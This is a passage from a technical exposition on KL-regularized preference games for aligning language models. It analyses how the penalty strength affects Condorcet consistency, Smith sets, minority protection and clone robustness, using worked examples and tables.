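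The ceiling on the divergence determines which maximal lottery π₀ is. Every equilibrium π in the sequence satisfies KL(π, μ) ≤ KL(p, μ) for every maximal lottery p, and by continuity so does π₀. It therefore has the smallest divergence from the reference of any maximal lottery. Only one maximal lottery can have this smallest divergence, because if two did, a mixture of them would also be maximal and would be closer to the reference than either. Every sequence of penalties shrinking to zero therefore has the same limit, so the whole path of equilibria converges to π₀.

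A tie shows how this choice works. Suppose that a and b tie, that a beats c by 70 to 30, and that b beats c by 55 to 45. Every mixture of a and b is a maximal lottery. If the reference gives a 60%, b 20% and c 20%, the closest of these mixtures keeps the reference odds of 3 to 1 between a and b, so the limit is 75% a and 25% b. The better record of a against c makes no difference in the limit. It does matter at positive penalties, where

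π(a)/π(b) = 3 × exp(0.15 π(c)/τ).

At τ = 0.1, c still has a probability of 4.6%, and the odds on a are 3.2 to 1. As τ shrinks further, π(c) vanishes much faster than τ, and the odds return to 3 to 1.

Exact ties are unusual in large populations, but a near-tie behaves like a tie until τ is about as small as the margin. If 50.5% of raters prefer one of two responses, the preferred response's equilibrium odds are only 1.05 times its reference odds at τ = 0.1, and 1.9 times at τ = 0.008. The maximal lottery would give that response all the probability.

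The rule for choosing among several equilibria has a longer history. Leal (2026), in *Which Nash Equilibrium?*, calls the closest equilibrium the information projection of the reference. When the reference is uniform, this is the equilibrium with the highest entropy. *The Curvature Shadow* (2026) credits that equivalence to a 1975 paper by Imre Csiszár. Leal also cites a counterpart in linear programming, where shrinking an entropy penalty to zero selects the optimal solution with the highest entropy. Both works leave it as a conjecture that a common family of algorithms that keep moving the reference makes the same choice.

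Even with a fixed reference, an algorithm may fail to reach the equilibrium when the penalty is weak. In Leal's experiments with a simplified form of poker, lowering a fixed penalty at first moved the result towards the highest-entropy equilibrium. When the penalty fell below a certain strength, the algorithm cycled instead of settling.

### The path of the 65/60/55 cycle

The table shows how the equilibrium of the cycle moves when the reference is even. The last column gives the best rival's win rate against the equilibrium. This rival ignores the penalty and always gives the response that does best against the equilibrium.

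| τ | a | b | c | KL from reference | Best rival wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0 | 53.3% |
| 1 | 34.5% | 32.7% | 32.8% | 0.0003 | 53.3% |
| 0.2 | 38.6% | 29.5% | 31.9% | 0.007 | 52.8% |
| 0.1 | 42.2% | 25.1% | 32.7% | 0.022 | 52.1% |
| 0.05 | 43.7% | 19.6% | 36.6% | 0.050 | 51.1% |
| 0.027 | 41.7% | 16.7% | 41.7% | 0.070 | 50.4% |
| 0.01 | 37.0% | 15.9% | 47.2% | 0.084 | 50.3% |
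| Limit at 0 | 33.3% | 16.7% | 50.0% | 0.087 | 50.0% |

The divergence rises steadily, but all three probabilities change direction along the way. At first a gains probability from both b and c because it has the best average record. As a grows, b falls most, since a beats b by 65 to 35. The decline of b then raises the probability of c, which loses only to b and beats a, now the most common response. The probability of a peaks at about 43.8%, near τ = 0.055, and then falls back to one third. The probability of b drops slightly below its final value before recovering.

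The penalty at which a and c draw level can be found exactly. Their average margins against the equilibrium are

(Mπ)(a) = 0.15 π(b) − 0.05 π(c)

(Mπ)(c) = 0.05 π(a) − 0.10 π(b).

Subtracting the first from the second, and using π(a) + π(c) = 1 − π(b), gives 0.05 − 0.30 π(b). With an even reference, the fixed-point equation then becomes

log(π(c)/π(a)) = (0.30/τ) × (1/6 − π(b)).

So c leads a exactly when b has less than its maximal-lottery probability of 1/6. The same algebra for the other pair gives

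log(π(a)/π(b)) = (0.30/τ) × (1/2 − π(c)).

When a and c have equal probability, π(b) = 1/6 and π(a) = π(c) = 5/12. Substituting these values into the second equation gives log 2.5 = 0.025/τ, so τ = 0.025/log 2.5 ≈ 0.027.

When the penalty τ is above 0.027, the most probable response is a, the Borda winner. Below that, it is c, which has the largest share of the maximal lottery. A developer who deployed only the most probable response could switch answers by changing this training parameter, even with the same raters and preferences. A less even reference changes the threshold only a little in this example. If the reference assigns 50% to a and 25% to each of the others, a and c are equally likely at τ = 0.024, with probability 4/9 each.

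The size of the majorities matters more. If every margin were half as large, with majorities of 57.5, 55 and 52.5%, a and c would be equally likely at a τ of about 0.014 instead of 0.027. Because developers normally use one τ for all prompts, the same training run can follow Borda scores on prompts where raters are nearly evenly divided and come close to maximal lotteries on prompts where majorities are large.

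Munos and colleagues tried penalties between 0.005 and 0.02 in their text-summarization experiments and chose 0.008. At that strength, the equilibrium of the cycle is 36.3% a, 15.9% b and 47.8% c, close to the maximal lottery. But this example understates the penalty's effect on whole texts, because its reference gives all three responses equal probability. With whole texts, the reference may give one summary 500 million times the probability of another, which at τ = 0.008 offsets a 16-point advantage in average win rate.

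The same experiments included a fixed-opponent model, trained only against the starting model, so its exact target is the best reply to the reference. A larger language model, acting as judge, preferred the summaries of a model trained by self-play to those of the fixed-opponent model 79% of the time. This suggests that the two targets were already far apart at τ = 0.008, but the evidence is weak because the fixed-opponent model did not reach its target. An exact best reply would have the highest possible penalized win rate against the starting model, but the fixed-opponent model scored 93.3% on this measure and the self-play model scored 98.1%.

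## Condorcet consistency

With a KL penalty, the preference game is not Condorcet consistent at any positive τ. Every response that the reference can give keeps some probability, so unless the reference gives only the Condorcet winner, the winner cannot reach probability 1, even when every rater ranks it first. Ma and colleagues list the axioms that Korkmaz established for the KL-regularized equilibrium, and Condorcet consistency is not among them. The failure depends on the reference staying fixed. Vojnović proves that when a network of agents keeps resetting the reference to the agents' current policies, a Condorcet winner attracts policies that start close enough to it.

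The Condorcet winner's share of the probability depends on the KL penalty, the size of its majorities and its reference probability. The failure of Condorcet consistency hardly matters when this share is 99.9%, but the share is not always that high.

### How much probability the winner loses

Suppose c beats every other response by a margin of at least d. Take as the rival in the basic inequality a policy that always gives c. Its divergence from the reference is log(1/μ(c)), so

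P(π, c) ≥ 1/2 + τ KL(π, μ) − τ log(1/μ(c)).

The equilibrium ties with this rival when it draws c and loses by at least d when it draws anything else, so P(π, c) is at most 1/2 − d(1 − π(c)). Combining the two, and dropping τ KL(π, μ) because it is never negative, gives

1 − π(c) ≤ (τ/d) log(1/μ(c)).

If c beats every other response 60–40 and has a reference probability of one third, then at τ = 0.01 the other responses together get at most 11% of the probability.

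The true loss is much smaller when the penalty is weak, because it shrinks exponentially. To see why, compare c with all the other responses taken together. Let ρ be the equilibrium's distribution over those other responses, given that it does not draw c, and let μ′ be the reference's distribution over them. Write D for the average margin of c over a draw from ρ, which is at least d. Against the equilibrium, c has an average margin of (1 − π(c))D, and a draw from ρ has an average margin of −π(c)D, since ρ ties with itself. The difference is D. Taking logarithms in the fixed-point equation for c and subtracting the average of the same equation over ρ gives

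log[π(c)/(1 − π(c))] = log[μ(c)/(1 − μ(c))] + D/τ + KL(ρ, μ′).

The last term is never negative, so the odds on the winner are at least its reference odds times e^(d/τ). It follows that

1 − π(c) ≤ [(1 − μ(c))/μ(c)] × e^(−d/τ).

In the example with 60–40 majorities, the other responses now get at most 0.009% instead of 11%. With only two responses, the odds are exactly the reference odds times e^(d/τ), so no better bound is possible using only d, τ and μ(c).

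Close contests need a much weaker penalty. For a winner with a reference probability of one third, the odds bound guarantees 99% probability when τ is below about d/5.3. This threshold is 0.019 for 60–40 majorities and 0.0019 for 51–49 majorities. Whatever τ a developer chooses, some majorities are too narrow for the guarantee to hold.

### A majority's first choice in second place

Suppose that 50 of 100 raters rank the responses c, a, b; 45 rank them a, b, c; and 5 rank them c, b, a. Then c beats both a and b by 55 to 45, and a beats b by 95 to 5. The maximal lottery selects c with certainty. Maura-Rivero and colleagues also define a weaker axiom, majority consistency, which requires a rule to return a response whenever at least half of the raters put it first. Since 55 raters put c first, a rule that returns anything else violates both Condorcet consistency and majority consistency.

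The table shows the equilibrium when the reference gives each response one third, and the smallest probability of c that each bound allows.

| τ | c | a | b | Odds bound for c | Linear bound for c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.7% | 37.4% | 27.9% | 34.5% | none |
| 0.2 | 43.2% | 44.4% | 12.4% | 39.1% | none |
| 0.1 | 53.8% | 41.1% | 5.1% | 45.2% | none |
| 0.05 | 68.6% | 29.6% | 1.8% | 57.6% | none |
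| 0.02 | 89.9% | 9.1% | 0.9% | 85.9% | 56.1% |
| 0.01 | 98.7% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 98.7% | 78.0% |

At τ = 1 and τ = 0.2, the most probable response is a, although a majority prefers c to it. The average margins against the equilibrium are

(Mπ)(a) = 0.45 π(b) − 0.05 π(c)

(Mπ)(c) = 0.05 π(a) + 0.05 π(b).

Subtracting the second from the first, and using the fact that the probabilities add up to 1, turns the fixed-point equation into

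log(π(a)/π(c)) = (0.45/τ) × (π(b) − 1/9).

So a is more probable than c exactly when b has probability greater than 1/9. When a and c are equally probable, b has probability 1/9 and a and c each have 4/9. The same algebra for a and b gives log(π(a)/π(b)) = (0.45/τ)(π(a) + π(b)), and substituting these probabilities gives log 4 = 0.25/τ. The order of a and c therefore switches at τ = 0.25/log 4, or about 0.18.

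This happens because a strong penalty favours the Borda leader, which is a, with 140 points to 110 for c and 50 for b. No rater ranks b first, but the reference policy produces it a third of the time, so b is a common opponent, and a beats it by 95 to 5. As the penalty weakens, b disappears from the equilibrium, which removes a's advantage, and c beats a head to head.

RLHF with evenly spread comparisons would favour a at every penalty strength. The preference game corrects this only when τ is below 0.18. Maura-Rivero and colleagues remark that a KL penalty leaves an RLHF model partway between its target and a pretrained model that is not guaranteed to be aligned. The same is true of a model trained on the preference game.

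### Three weaker demands

A developer might require less than certainty, such as that a Condorcet winner get more than half of the probability, be the most probable response, or be more probable than it was under the reference policy.

If the winner's reference probability μ(c) is below one half, the odds bound guarantees it more than half the probability whenever τ is below d/log((1 − μ(c))/μ(c)). This threshold is 0.072 in the 100-rater example, though c actually keeps more than half up to about τ = 0.124. With 1,000 equally likely responses and a winner that beats each of the others 60–40, the guarantee holds only for τ below 0.014.

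With a uniform reference, it is easier for a Condorcet winner to be the most probable response than to hold more than half of the probability. In the 100-rater example, c is the most probable response up to τ = 0.18, although it has less than half of the probability between τ = 0.124 and 0.18. With an uneven reference, a Condorcet winner can fail to be the most probable response even when there are only two responses. In the earlier case, a response preferred 60–40 with a 10% reference probability reached only 23% at τ = 0.1.

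The Condorcet winner c is more likely under π than under the reference μ at every τ. The fixed-point equation multiplies μ(c) by exp((Mπ)(c)/τ + KL(π, μ)), and this factor is greater than 1 because c has a positive average margin against any policy that sometimes gives another response, and the divergence is never negative. But the gain can be small, and another response can gain more. At τ = 1 in the 100-rater example, c rises from 33.3% to 34.7% while a rises to 37.4%.

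Weakening the penalty can also lower the Condorcet winner's probability. Suppose that c beats a by 95 to 5 and b by 51 to 49, that a and b tie, and that the reference gives c 5%, a 85% and b 10%. When τ falls from 0.05 to 0.025, the probability of c falls from 47.7% to 43.6%. At τ = 0.05, the equilibrium still gives a about 6%, and c's large margin over a raises c's probability. At τ = 0.025, a has almost no probability, and c's two-point margin over b only partly offsets b's higher reference probability. As τ shrinks further, the probability of c eventually rises again and approaches 100%.

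### When no single response wins

When there is no Condorcet winner, the usual substitute is the Smith set, the smallest set of responses whose members all beat every response outside it. If a Condorcet winner exists, it is the set's only member. Liu and colleagues proved that if no two responses tie, every maximal lottery puts all its probability on the Smith set. A lottery with some probability outside the set loses to a rival that draws from the same lottery but redraws until it gets a member of the set. The rival ties with the part of the lottery inside the set and beats the part outside.

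With a KL penalty, the responses outside the set also keep some probability. Let S be the Smith set, suppose that each member beats each outsider by at least d, and let p be a maximal lottery of the game played on S alone. Against the equilibrium π, p at least breaks even when π draws a member and wins by at least d when π draws an outsider. The basic inequality with p as the rival then gives

1 − π(S) ≤ (τ/d) KL(p, μ).

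If S contains only c, the divergence is log(1/μ(c)) and this is the earlier bound.

For an exponential version, write π_S and μ_S for the equilibrium and the reference, each conditioned on drawing a member of S. Comparing the average member with the average outsider, as before, shows that the odds on S are at least the reference odds times

exp(d/τ − KL(π_S, μ_S)).

The subtracted divergence measures how much training has redistributed probability within the set. It is at most log(1/s), where s is the smallest probability μ_S gives to any member, so the loss still shrinks exponentially as τ goes to zero.

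For example, if we add to the 65/60/55 cycle a fourth response that loses to each of the others by 70 to 30, and the reference gives each response 25%, the maximal lottery's divergence from the reference is 0.375. At τ = 0.1, the linear upper bound on the fourth response's probability is 18.7%, and the actual probability is 4.4%.

Unlike a Condorcet winner, a Smith set can lose probability relative to the reference. Suppose that b beats a by 90 to 10, a beats c, c beats b, and all three beat an option e outside the set by 51 to 49. The reference gives a and e 49% each, and b and c 1% each. At τ = 0.05 the equilibrium gives a 26.7%, b 12.5%, c 1.4% and e 59.3%, so the set's total falls from 51% to 41%. As b gains probability, a's expected win rate falls far more than e's, because a loses to b by 80 points and e loses to b by only two.

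### Whole texts and classes of answers

For whole texts, log(1/μ(c)) can be so large that the bounds guarantee almost nothing. It is about 69 for the 100-token text in the earlier example. At τ = 0.008, the penalty Munos and colleagues chose for summarization, unanimous support multiplies the odds on a response by about e^62.5. If every rater preferred this text to every other and had no preference among the rest, its equilibrium probability would be only about 0.1%.

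A developer would not usually want one exact wording to get all the probability. Halpern and colleagues point out that the same substantive answer can vary in phrasing, order or length, and that raters' preferences among these variants usually have little to do with the quality that the feedback should capture. The total probability of all the texts that give the winning answer is therefore a better measure than the probability of any one of them.

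Let C be such a class of texts. Suppose its members tie with one another and each beats every text outside by at least d. The rival to use in the basic inequality is now the reference conditioned on C, whose divergence from the full reference is log(1/μ(C)). The result is

1 − π(C) ≤ (τ/d) log(1/μ(C)).

The bound depends on the total reference probability of the class, not on the probability of each text. If the reference model gives the winning answer a third of the time and that answer wins by 55 to 45, then at τ = 0.008 at most 17.6% of the probability goes to other answers. If the texts in the class are identical copies, they also have the same margins against texts outside it, so the class acts as a single response and the odds bound lowers this limit to 0.4%.

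Small preferences about wording weaken the guarantee without destroying it. If margins inside the class can be as large as ε, the same argument gives

1 − π(C) ≤ [τ log(1/μ(C)) + ε]/(d + ε).

With ε = 0.01, which allows 51–49 preferences between wordings, the 17.6% rises to 31%. Using a maximal lottery on the class as the rival, as in the Smith-set bound, could be much worse. If raters slightly preferred one wording to all the others, the maximal lottery would put all its probability on that wording, and its divergence from the reference could again be about 69.

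### Changing the payoff

A developer can also change what the players compete for. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, replaced the payoff P(a,b) in the plain game with Ψ(P(a,b)), where Ψ can be any function from win rates to numbers. Assuming that no two responses tie, they proved that the game is Condorcet consistent exactly when

Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(1/2) for t above 1/2, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for t below 1/2.

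The function only has to put majority wins and majority losses on the correct sides of its value at a tie, and need not increase with the win rate. For the solution to stay inside the Smith set, a function that is continuous at 1/2 must also satisfy Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2), so that one player's gain over a tie equals the other's loss. Both the log-odds log(t/(1 − t)) and the win rate itself meet these two conditions.

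Shi and colleagues take this as evidence that the plain game is robust to errors in a learned preference model. Such a model distorts the true win rates, but the game still finds the Condorcet winner if the model gets the direction of every majority right. They warn that staying inside the Smith set also requires the model's predictions for the two orders of a pair to add up to 1, which several preference models in use do not guarantee.

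Their theorems do not cover regularization towards a reference model, which they leave to future work. The fixed-point equation shows that their robustness result does not carry over to the KL-regularized game. With a KL penalty, the equilibrium depends on the size of each payoff relative to τ, so two payoff functions that both lead to the Condorcet winner in the unregularized game can give it very different probabilities in the regularized one.

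Shi and colleagues consider a payoff function that jumps at 1/2 and depends only on which side has the majority. If each majority win counts as a margin of 1/2, however narrow, c gets 98.7% in the 100-rater example at τ = 0.1, compared with 53.8% under the ordinary payoff. With an even reference, a Condorcet winner is then the most probable response at every τ, because it wins every contest by the maximum margin and no response can do better against the equilibrium.

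The drawback is that a lead of 50.1 to 49.9 counts as much as unanimity, so a few raters can reverse the largest possible payoff. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent deployments already discard majority size by reducing several raters' judgments to one majority label before fitting a reward model. The resulting rewards rank responses by the number of majority contests they win, which puts a Condorcet winner first.

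### Whether a narrow majority should take everything

In the 100-rater example, 45 raters rank c last, yet a Condorcet-consistent rule must always give c. Some researchers consider this a fault in the axiom. Shi and colleagues cite Xiao and colleagues' argument that if 51% of raters prefer one of two answers, a model should not ignore the other 49%. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, add that such a rule is fragile, because a tiny shift in opinion around an even split moves all the probability from one answer to the other.

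Kim and colleagues propose a different axiom, population-proportional alignment, which requires each response's probability to be at least some positive fraction of the share of raters who put it first. No rule can satisfy both this axiom and Condorcet consistency. In a 51–49 split between two responses, proportionality requires giving the minority's choice some probability, while Condorcet consistency requires giving it none. The regularized equilibrium satisfies the weakest form of the proportionality axiom if the reference gives every response some probability, because every response then keeps some probability at equilibrium. In the 100-rater example at τ = 0.1, it gives c 53.8% and a 41.1%, close to their 55% and 45% shares of first choices.

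Liu and colleagues offer a reply to this defence of the penalty. Without ties, the plain game already mixes responses whenever there is no Condorcet winner, which they describe as preserving minority preferences without explicit regularization. (If a single response is an equilibrium, nothing beats it, so in the absence of ties it beats everything else.)

This reply does not apply to the 49% in a two-way split, where there is always a Condorcet winner. Mixing also fails to protect some minorities when there is no Condorcet winner. Liu and colleagues give an example with four responses in a cycle, in which every contest ends two to one. A beats B, B beats C and D, C beats A and D, and D beats A. The only equilibrium gives A, B and C a probability of one third each and D zero, although at least a third of raters prefer D in each of its contests.

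The KL penalty is a poor way to protect minorities, because it protects whichever answers the reference model already tends to give. With the same 51–49 split among raters and τ = 0.1, the equilibrium gives the majority's answer 90.9% of the time if the reference gives it 90% of the time, but only 10.9% if the reference gives it 10%.

Shi and colleagues examine a more exact target, which they credit to Xiao and colleagues. When a Bradley–Terry model with rewards r(y) describes the raters' preferences, the policy should be proportional to exp(r(y)), so that two answers with 51% and 49% support get odds of 51 to 49. They prove that no smooth payoff function can achieve this in the unregularized game, and suggest that regularization may be crucial. Regularization is enough in at least one case. With log-odds payoffs, the payoff for y against z is r(y) − r(z), so the fixed-point equation becomes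 π(y) ∝ μ(y) exp(r(y)/τ), which equals the target policy when the reference is uniform and τ = 1.

A rule can also spread probability across the responses and still give the Condorcet winner the most. Kim and colleagues make each response's probability proportional to its lowest win rate against any other response, which is an upper limit on the share of raters who could have ranked it first. This lowest win rate is above one half for a Condorcet winner and below one half for every other response, so the winner is always the most probable. In the 100-rater example, the rule, which uses no reference policy, gives c 52.4%, a 42.9% and b 4.8%.

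Sharing probability proportionally lowers the win rate. Kim and colleagues tested the methods on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Against a film drawn at random, their proportional rule won 59.9% of comparisons and the unregularized preference game won 77.1%. The proportional rule gave every film a probability of at least 49% of its share of first choices on average, while the preference game gave zero probability to at least one film that some people ranked first.

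## Clones and near-duplicate responses

A language model can word one answer in many ways, and a training method should not favour an answer merely because it comes in more versions. Maximal lotteries satisfy this requirement. The regularized equilibrium satisfies it only in some cases, depending on how much probability the extra versions add under the reference policy and whether raters prefer some versions to others.

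### Identical copies

Let B be a set of identical copies. They have the same margin against every response, so they also have the same average margin against the equilibrium π. The exponential in the fixed-point equation is then the same for all of them, and for any two copies b and b′

π(b)/π(b′) = μ(b)/μ(b′).

Training leaves the split between copies exactly where the reference policy put it. Adding up the fixed-point equation over the whole set gives

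π(B) = μ(B) exp((Mπ)(b)/τ)/Z.

The copies' total probability, π(B), satisfies the equation for a single response with reference probability μ(B). The equations for the other responses depend on the copies only through π(B). Since the equilibrium is unique, the copies together get the same probability as a single response with their combined reference probability would.

Copying a response harms the other responses only if the copies raise its total probability under the reference policy. Suppose raters prefer A to B by 60 to 40, τ is 0.1, and the reference policy gives A and B equal probability. The regularized Nash policy then chooses A 73% of the time. If three copies of B share B's half of the reference probability, A stays at 73%. If the reference policy is uniform over all four responses, B's total reference probability rises to three quarters, the odds on A fall from e to e/3, and A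 drops to 48%. With ten copies of B and a uniform reference policy, A drops to 21%.

When a clear majority prefers A to B, a weaker KL penalty reduces the probability A loses to copies of B. With k copies of B and a uniform reference, A keeps more than half the probability as long as the penalty weight τ is below m/log k, where m is A's margin. For m = 0.1, that limit is 0.091 with three copies and 0.043 with ten. If A and B tie, A gets 1/(1 + k) at every τ, so weakening the penalty doesn't help.

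Copies can also change the order of the other responses. In the 65/60/55 cycle with a uniform reference and τ = 0.1, a gets 42.2%, b 25.1% and c 32.7%. With three copies of c and a reference that is uniform over all five responses, a gets 22.4%, b gets 24.5% and the copies of c together get 53.1%. b overtakes a because the copies make c a more common opponent, and c beats a but loses to b. Under the maximal lottery, a stays ahead of b however many copies of c there are.

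Economists know this problem from the quantal response equilibrium, which has the same equation when the reference is uniform. *Statistical Equilibrium of Optimistic Beliefs* (2025) traces it to the logit version's assumption that adding an action never changes the odds between two others whose payoffs stay fixed. Each copy of B then has the same odds against A as B had alone, and the copies' probabilities add up. Hilbe (2010), in *Equilibrium notions and framing effects*, gives an example where a copy matters even as the noise goes to zero. Two players earn 180 each if both choose "high" and 90 each if both choose "low", and one of them also has a safe option. The quantal response equilibrium approaches the high outcome with one safe option but the low outcome when that option appears twice, although the Nash equilibria are the same.

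Hilbe also proved that no method of solving games can depend smoothly on the payoffs, ignore duplicates and still treat dominated strategies as inferior. The same argument applies to preference games. Suppose a rule depends smoothly on the margins and on nothing else, ignores duplicates and treats all labels alike. Let a compete against three versions of b that tie with one another, and let F(m₁, m₂, m₃) be a's probability when its margins over them are m₁, m₂ and m₃.

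- With margins m, m and m + t, the first two versions are copies. With margins m, m + t and m + t, the last two are. Merging the copies gives the same three-response problem in both cases, so F(m, m, m + t) = F(m, m + t, m + t) for every t.
- Differentiating at t = 0 shows that a small change in the second margin alone has no first-order effect on a's probability. Since labels do not matter, the same holds for the other two margins, and hence for a change in all three at once.
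- A change in all three at once is the same as a change in a's margin over a single b. With two responses, a's probability therefore cannot depend on the margin at all.

Such a rule would treat a 51–49 split and a 99–1 split alike. Maximal lotteries avoid this conclusion because they are not smooth and jump from one response to the other at an even split. The regularized equilibrium is smooth, and it can be unaffected by copies only because it also depends on the reference. If the copies share reference probability, merging two versions of b gives a response with twice the reference probability of the third, so the two merged problems in the first step are no longer the same.

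### Many wordings in a language model

For a language model, the reference is normally the model's own distribution over texts, which already includes every wording. If the model gives answer B half the time, all the wordings of B share that half, however many there are. The number of possible wordings therefore does no harm by itself, but how often the model gives the answer does matter, and earlier training can increase it. A model fine-tuned on data that repeats one answer in many paraphrases will tend to give that answer more often, and preference training then starts from that inflated probability.

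Using a finite sample of responses can also give near-duplicates extra reference probability. Suppose a model always gives A in the same words and gives B in new words each time, and that a sample of eight contains four of each. If the developer counts every sample equally, A and B each have a reference probability of one half, and a 60–40 preference for A gives A a final probability of 73% at τ = 0.1. If the developer first deletes repeated texts and then weights the remaining five equally, A has a reference probability of one fifth and a final probability of 40%. Deleting exact repeats favours B here because it removes three copies of A but none of B's near-duplicates.

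Combining several models can have the opposite effect. In some of the networks that Vojnović studies, each model's reference is a weighted geometric mean of the policies of the models it observes. Suppose two equally weighted models each give A half the time and B half the time. A has one wording, and B has two that raters consider equivalent. When giving B, one model uses the first wording nine times in ten, and the other uses the second nine times in ten. The geometric mean is 0.5 for A but only √(0.45 × 0.05) = 0.15 for each wording of B. After rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1, B's share of the reference is 37.5%, although both models gave it 50%.

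### Versions that raters rank

Raters often prefer one version of an answer to another. Let B now be a component with total equilibrium probability q. Let ρ and ν be the conditional distributions within B under the equilibrium π and the reference μ, so that π(i) = q ρ(i) and μ(i) = μ(B) ν(i) for each member i.

All members do equally well against outsiders. Let s be the part of a member's average margin that comes from those contests. The rest comes from contests inside the component and equals q (Mρ)(i), because the opponent draws a member of B with probability q. The fixed-point equation becomes

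q ρ(i) = μ(B) ν(i) exp(s/τ) exp(q (Mρ)(i)/τ)/Z.

Only ν(i) and the last exponential vary from member to member, so

ρ(i) ∝ ν(i) exp((Mρ)(i)/(τ/q)).

This is the fixed-point equation for the component on its own, but with penalty τ/q instead of τ. The earlier formula for the normalizing constant applies to it, so the sum of ν(i) exp(q (Mρ)(i)/τ) over the component is exp(−KL(ρ, ν)). Adding up the full equation over the component then gives

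q = μ(B) exp(s/τ) exp(−KL(ρ, ν))/Z.

Both formulas show that composition consistency fails. The split inside B differs from the one the rule would give for B alone, which would use penalty τ. B's total probability also differs from that of a single response, because the effect is the same as multiplying B's reference probability by exp(−KL(ρ, ν)). This factor is below 1 whenever training changes the split.

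The penalty inside the component is stronger because the opponent in the game is the equilibrium policy. If that policy rarely gives answer B, two versions of B are rarely compared with each other. For an answer with a total probability of 1% at τ = 0.1, the effective penalty is 10, and even a unanimous preference for one version multiplies the odds on it by only 1.05. In practice, a better wording would usually also win more often against other answers. That advantage is not diluted in the same way, but the versions then no longer form a component.

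In a milder case, two rewordings replace c in the 65/60/55 cycle and share its reference probability equally, with 70% of raters preferring the first. At τ = 0.1, their combined probability is 31.9%, only slightly below c's original 32.7%, but the first rewording gets just 65% of that total. It would get 88% if the two rewordings were the only responses.

The loss of total probability is small if raters barely distinguish the versions and the penalty is strong. If no margin inside the component exceeds ε, the exponents q (Mρ)(i)/τ lie between −qε/τ and qε/τ, and Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded quantities, gives

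KL(ρ, ν) ≤ (qε/τ)²/2.

If preferences between versions are at most 51 to 49, ε is 0.01. At τ = 0.1, the factor exp(−KL(ρ, ν)) is then at least 0.995, so the near-copies act almost exactly as one response. Small differences in wording matter more when the penalty is weaker. At τ = 0.008, which Munos and colleagues chose for summarization, the factor is only guaranteed to be at least 0.46.

### A worse version of a tied answer

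The loss can be large, and weakening the penalty may increase it. Suppose A and B tie and the reference policy gives each a probability of 50%, so each also gets 50% in equilibrium. Now suppose B comes in two versions, B₁ and B₂, each with half of B's reference probability. Every rater prefers B₁ to B₂. Half the raters rank both above A and half rank both below A, so both versions still tie with A.

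Since the contests with A are all even, the two formulas reduce to

ρ(B₁)/ρ(B₂) = exp(q/(2τ)) and q/(1 − q) = exp(−KL(ρ, ν)).

The table gives the solution at several penalties.

| τ | A | B₁ | B₂ | B₁ and B₂ together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.2% | 28.0% | 21.8% | 49.8% |
| 0.2 | 53.6% | 35.3% | 11.1% | 46.4% |
| 0.1 | 58.5% | 36.9% | 4.6% | 41.5% |
| 0.05 | 63.9% | 35.1% | 1.0% | 36.1% |
| Limit at 0 | 66.7% | 33.3% | 0% | 33.3% |

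B has lost probability to A, although no rater has changed their mind about A and B. This happens because the penalty applies to individual texts. As in the earlier example of a tie, the limit at zero penalty keeps the reference odds, which favor A over B₁ by two to one. Two thirds of the probability that B₂ loses therefore goes to A.

More generally, if the raters' favourite version has a share s of B's reference probability, B's odds against a tied single response are multiplied by s in the limit. If the best wording makes up only 1% of B's reference probability, a tie between A and B ends at about 99 to 1 in A's favour. A real answer A would also have good and bad wordings, so its odds would shrink too, and the answer whose best wording is rarer in the reference would lose.

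If a strict majority prefers B to A, the effect disappears as τ goes to zero. When 60% of raters prefer both versions of B to A, adding the worse version lowers B's total probability from 73% to 62% at τ = 0.1, but both figures approach 100% as τ shrinks. If the majority is narrow, the effect fades only when the penalty is very weak. When 50.5% of raters prefer both versions of B, the two together have only 45% at τ = 0.01 and reach 50% at about τ = 0.007.

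These comparisons assume that B₁ inherits B₂'s reference probability when B₂ is absent. A developer could instead drop B₂'s probability and rescale the rest, which gives A two thirds of the reference probability and B₁ one third. B₁ alone then gets 33.3% at every penalty. It gets the same share with B₂ present as τ approaches 0, so adding B₂ doesn't lower B₁'s probability in that limit. At τ = 0.1, adding B₂ raises the combined probability of the B answers from 33.3% to 41.5%. Adding an identical copy of an answer also raises the combined probability of the answer and its copy under this convention.

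### Why no choice of references helps

A developer cannot avoid the problem by choosing a reference for each list of responses if that choice depends only on which responses are on the list. For example, with three responses a, b and c and all pairs tied, the regularized equilibrium is the reference.

The ties could come from raters for whom b and c form a component. Cloning consistency then requires a to have the same probability in the full list as in the list {a, b}. The ties could also come from raters for whom a and c form a component, in which case b must have the same probability in both lists. The probabilities of a and b in {a, b} sum to 1, so c must have probability zero in the full list. Exchanging the labels in this argument shows that a and b must also have probability zero, which is impossible.

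The argument does not depend on KL divergence. It shows that no rule can satisfy cloning consistency if it depends only on the pairwise shares and always returns exactly one lottery. The result does not apply to maximal lotteries, which return all the lotteries in a tie, or to random dictatorship, which uses whole rankings. Having exactly one equilibrium is convenient for training, but for such rules it is incompatible with cloning consistency.

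The uniqueness theorem for maximal lotteries leads to a weaker conclusion, provided its standing conditions hold. For a given τ, suppose the reference for each finite list is a language model's distribution restricted to that list, and that every response has positive probability. The rule then depends only on the shares of raters, varies continuously with them and always returns a single lottery, so it meets the conditions on fractions, convexity, continuity and decisiveness. It fails unanimity because a response that every rater rejects still keeps some probability.

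This failure does not exempt the regularized rule from the theorem, because the rule meets the weaker condition that Brandl and Brandt use in place of unanimity. The original framework of Brandl and colleagues also restricts lotteries to rational probabilities, whereas the exponentials in the regularized equilibrium usually produce irrational ones. Brandl and Brandt removed this restriction, so their version of the theorem applies. It implies that the regularized rule must violate population consistency or composition consistency. Since the rule violates composition consistency, the theorem does not determine whether it satisfies population consistency. The list of axioms that Ma and colleagues credit to Korkmaz includes population consistency but no axiom about clones.

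### Copies and the axioms of Nash equilibrium

A companion theorem deals with identical copies in the payoff matrix instead of components in the rankings. Brandl and Brandt (2023), in *A Robust Characterization of Nash Equilibrium*, consider rules that assign to every game a set of permitted strategy profiles, one strategy for each player. They use three axioms:

- **Consequentialism.** A player can shift probability freely between copies, and deleting a copy changes neither the probabilities of that player's other actions nor the other players' strategies.
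- **Consistency.** If the rule permits a profile in two games, it also permits the profile when a coin toss decides which of the two games the players are in.
- **Rationality.** An action that beats all of a player's other actions, whatever the opponents do, gets some probability.

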